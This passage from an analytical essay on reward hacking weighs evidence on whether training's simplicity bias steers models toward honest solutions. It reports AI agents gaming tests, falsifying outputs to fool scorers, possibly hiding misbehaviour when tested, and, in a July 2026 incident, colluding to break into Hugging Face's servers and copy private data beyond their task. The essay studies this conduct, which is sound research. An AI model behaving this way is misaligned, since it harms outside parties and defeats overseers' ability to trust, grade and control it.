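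This experiment bears on the optimists' reply that simple exploits do only mild damage. Ending a program early is about as simple as an exploit can be, yet learning to do it changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether training favors honest solutions, because honest programs earned no reward and the prompt supplied the exploits.

Other results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment and found only some of the wider misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without the most serious kinds of misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests became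 more deceptive about its tools as training continued, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training with human feedback, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable helped limit the spread. The third method keeps the model from associating hacking with being bad, and Jose and Stastny confirmed that it helps. They also tried to teach the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents. After learning to hack, the resulting model behaved worse than models not trained on the documents, even though it approved of hacking when questioned and defended that view in debates. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

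### How much developers repaired

Some developers report low rates of hacking and say they worked hard to achieve them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company had an agent try to hack its training environments and used the findings to repair them over several rounds. During the final reinforcement learning run, Xiaomi detected hacking in less than 2% of attempts.

A hacking rate just under 2% could still mean about 500 hacks per training step, because each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. In Lyu and colleagues' much smaller experiment, exploits began to take over when rewarded ones made up about 0.75% of answers.

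Xiaomi kept many of these hacks from earning reward. On most of its coding tasks, a grading agent examined attempts that had passed the tests and set the reward to zero for any that it confirmed had relied on a leaked or external answer. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, one of them by copying. Before the correction, the copied solution has an advantage of 1 − 8/16, or 0.5, so training makes copying more common. The correction changes that advantage to 0 − 7/16, or about −0.44, which reverses the effect. In Lyu's terms, Xiaomi reduced exposure by lowering the rate at which the scorer accepted the exploit.

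Xiaomi also trained a version of its smaller model without the grading agent. Under pressure to pass more tests, policies trained this way increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Policies trained with the agent wrote smaller and more precise patches, but the agent had explicitly favoured such patches, so this isn't evidence that training naturally produces them.

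The low rate in training doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. The same smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, searched for leaked answers in four of Gui's ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gui chose difficult tasks, combined three runs of each and counted searches that found nothing.

Hacking is also hard to detect. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's visible actions and the score, and it correctly judged whether a run involved hacking 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the runs with hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those without. Xiaomi's auditors must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of honest runs, or they would have flagged far more than 2% overall, but they may still have missed many hacks.

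Anthropic's models show the clearest improvement. In 2025, users reported that Claude models were solving benchmark tasks by reading future fixes, and Gui believes that the company has since resolved this. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Anthropic's Sara Price as saying that the main defence has been "strengthening environments". This suggests that stronger environments contributed to the fall in cheating, though it doesn't show by how much. METR warns that a sharp fall in bad behaviour could also mean that models have learned to evade detection. Gui recorded every command, so Claude could not have hidden a search for fixes, but it could have refrained from searching because it recognized that it was being tested.

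Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment would remove 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks in four of their seven categories of weakness. It would not help when the grader treats a crash as success or when the tests fail to capture what the task requires. A tendency to hack can also survive when no hack earns reward. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every hacked answer from the training data, but the model still hacked far more often than before training. The remaining answers came from a model that had been told hacking was acceptable, and the reasoning in them may have passed on the tendency.

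### Automatic scores and human preferences

Optimists can reply that none of this counts against RLHF, because these models learned to cheat from automatic scores. The distinction is reasonable, since a person can give credit to a model that admits it is stuck, while a test usually scores that as zero, like any other failure. A careful rater may also notice that a program ends before the tests begin. Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models is consistent with the reply, since the one that went straight to reinforcement learning cheated far more than the one trained mainly on examples. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained with human preferences on the same tasks, so it can't show that human feedback would have prevented the cheating.

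The reply also gives up much of the original argument. If training favours intended solutions because they are simple, it should favour working programs over tricks that fool a test, wherever the reward comes from. Anyone who says that human preferences make the difference is crediting the quality of the reward rather than simplicity, and length bias and sycophancy show that rewards based on human preferences have flaws that models readily exploit. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that automatic scoring has reproduced an old problem of RLHF, because the makers of training environments now disagree about what counts as success, as raters did before.

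Early assistants were also less capable and had fewer tools than today's agents, so their good record can't be credited to human feedback alone. Even if human feedback did protect them, that would be limited reassurance about coding agents, which, according to Gui, are trained mostly on automatic scores.

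## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: a long exploit in practice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and most of them seem to have broken in as a step towards fooling its scorer. The break-in took far more steps than padding an answer or rewriting a test, so it is the kind of exploit that sceptics expect from more capable models.

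Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's investigation, which a longer technical report describes in full. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of METR and Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

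### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

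On 8 July, one agent decided its task was impossible and left a request for help on an internal service the agents shared, and others answered. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others.

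The agents also found ways onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. The next day, agents used several previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They gained wide access and copied some private data. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

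### A cheat that would already have worked

The agents could have passed without any of this. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness.

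The agents therefore spent days looking for a way to deceive a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, while others tried to falsify the record or interfere with the scoring. These projects led them to search for credentials, since Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts that revealed how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, none of this work raised their scores.

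### Answers or the scorer?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI gave a similar account in August and called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. They had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found.

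| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its labels in detail. The two motives also overlap, since a record of a successful attempt might show both how to solve the task and how the scorer graded the attempt.

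Two other facts support the investigators' reading. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a valid solution. They could also calculate their flags, so they would have learned nothing from an answer key. The messages fit this reading too, since most activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began concerned how to get a cheat past the scorer.

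The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since OpenAI also says that reasoning about the grader kept agents working after they had the flag. But it matters for the simplicity argument, because stealing an answer is a simple exploit, even if the answer is hard to reach, while studying a scorer to deceive it is a convoluted one.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small tests, such as making a command appear to print a different word. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors see something other than those transcripts.

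### Compared with the honest solution

The break-in was surely more complicated than the exploit the agents already had. They set that simpler exploit aside because they thought it would earn nothing, and then tried harder ones. This fits the suggestion that convoluted exploits are rare partly because simple ones usually work. The agents switched exploits by reasoning within a single run, whereas Lyu and colleagues' policies switched through training.

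It is harder to say whether the break-in was more complicated than the honest solution, because many of the tasks may not have had one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended weakness is useless in 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An agent with an impossible task could have honestly reported that it was impossible. That is far simpler than attacking a company, but it would have scored zero. These tasks are therefore an extreme case of Cotra's point about honesty earning less reward, and they can't test the weaker claim that simplicity decides between behaviors that earn equal reward.

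The other 700 tasks, each solved by at least one model, allow a fairer comparison. Exploiting a known weakness in one program is expert work, but it probably takes less effort than a campaign in which hundreds of agents combine several new flaws. Agents with these tasks also seem to have stayed away from the board. If the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed, agents discussed at most 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700, or 2%.

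This is the most encouraging part of the case for optimists. It resembles Lyu and colleagues' results on easy problems, where no exploit spread. But simplicity may not be the reason. An agent that solves its task quickly has little time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents took part more often when they could reason for longer.

### How sharing shortens a long exploit

Communication between agents can make a long exploit much easier to reach. Suppose an exploit has ten steps and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any given step. An agent on its own would complete the exploit once in 10^20 attempts. If 700 agents all try each step and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is

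1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9% for each step, and about 99% for all ten

The example assumes that agents can recognize when a step has worked, which isn't always true. The agents in July often misread their results and put a good deal of effort into wrong theories. But the example still shows why a large group of agents can find an exploit that is far beyond any single run. Discoveries can also outlast the agents that make them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system.

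For the same reason, the 700 attackers are closer to a single observation of what such a group can do than to 700 independent pieces of evidence. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. If the first request for help had gone unanswered, perhaps none of the others would have attacked anyone.

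Hacking was also the agents' assigned job. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block it, to measure the models' full ability. An agent that has spent days trying to break into one program may need to change its behavior only slightly to break into another, while an assistant asked to summarize a report would have to change much more.

The exploit was also incomplete. The agents got into Hugging Face but never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, at least during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The case shows that current agents can carry out a break-in of this kind, but not that they can use one to gain reward, which they would have to do before training could reinforce it.

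### What earlier training had rewarded

The July runs were an evaluation, so they can't show what training would select. OpenAI's review of the research model's earlier training is more relevant. In May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open without internet access, and it tried to get around the restriction. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began to exchange requests.

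Some of this behaviour was rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time on a mock social media site that had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and succeeded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

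These observations come from a developer's real training, unlike most of the experiments with planted flaws. They suggest that reward can reinforce fairly elaborate exploits once a model produces them, as the unreachability explanation predicts. But none of these exploits was harder than honest work, because copying a library is easier than rebuilding it, and the site offered no honest way to set the time. OpenAI also says that most of the reward hacks it sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites, though they have become more complex as models have improved.

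The rewards may not have caused the rise, since the model was also becoming more skilled during the run. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the scope of their investigation, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report. According to The Decoder, METR had asked in July for this kind of inquiry, including into whether anyone could trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

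Rewards for cheating also don't explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others. If each run earns reward only for its own result, training should discourage such sacrifices. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from tasks on which it had trained models to work together. Collaboration that was useful in training thus seems to have generalized to a setting where nobody wanted it, much as InstructGPT's instruction-following had generalized to French.

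### How the two explanations fit

The July agents had the skill, tools and time that earlier assistants lacked. Sceptics think this explains how the agents could carry out the break-in. They attribute the decision to try it to the persistence and successful cheating in earlier training, for which there is some evidence.

The claim that simplicity bias protects against reward exploits must also assume that training's bias toward honest solutions stops helping when honest work can't earn the reward. This is plausible because the activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks. But the protection then depends on developers setting only tasks that models can solve honestly, which OpenAI says is difficult to ensure at the scale of its training.

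The network did not have to store such a long chain of actions, so simplicity bias need not have prevented it on impossible tasks, as optimists might argue it should have. A rule such as "keep looking for a way to pass" is short, and a capable model can work out the steps as it goes. If training favours simple rules, it could favour this one as easily as "do the task as intended" wherever both earn the same reward.

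OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and misleading messages from other agents. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using the instructions and software from its released products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. If that result holds up, the good conduct of released assistants may depend heavily on their instructions, and we can't tell from their record how much training alone would have achieved.
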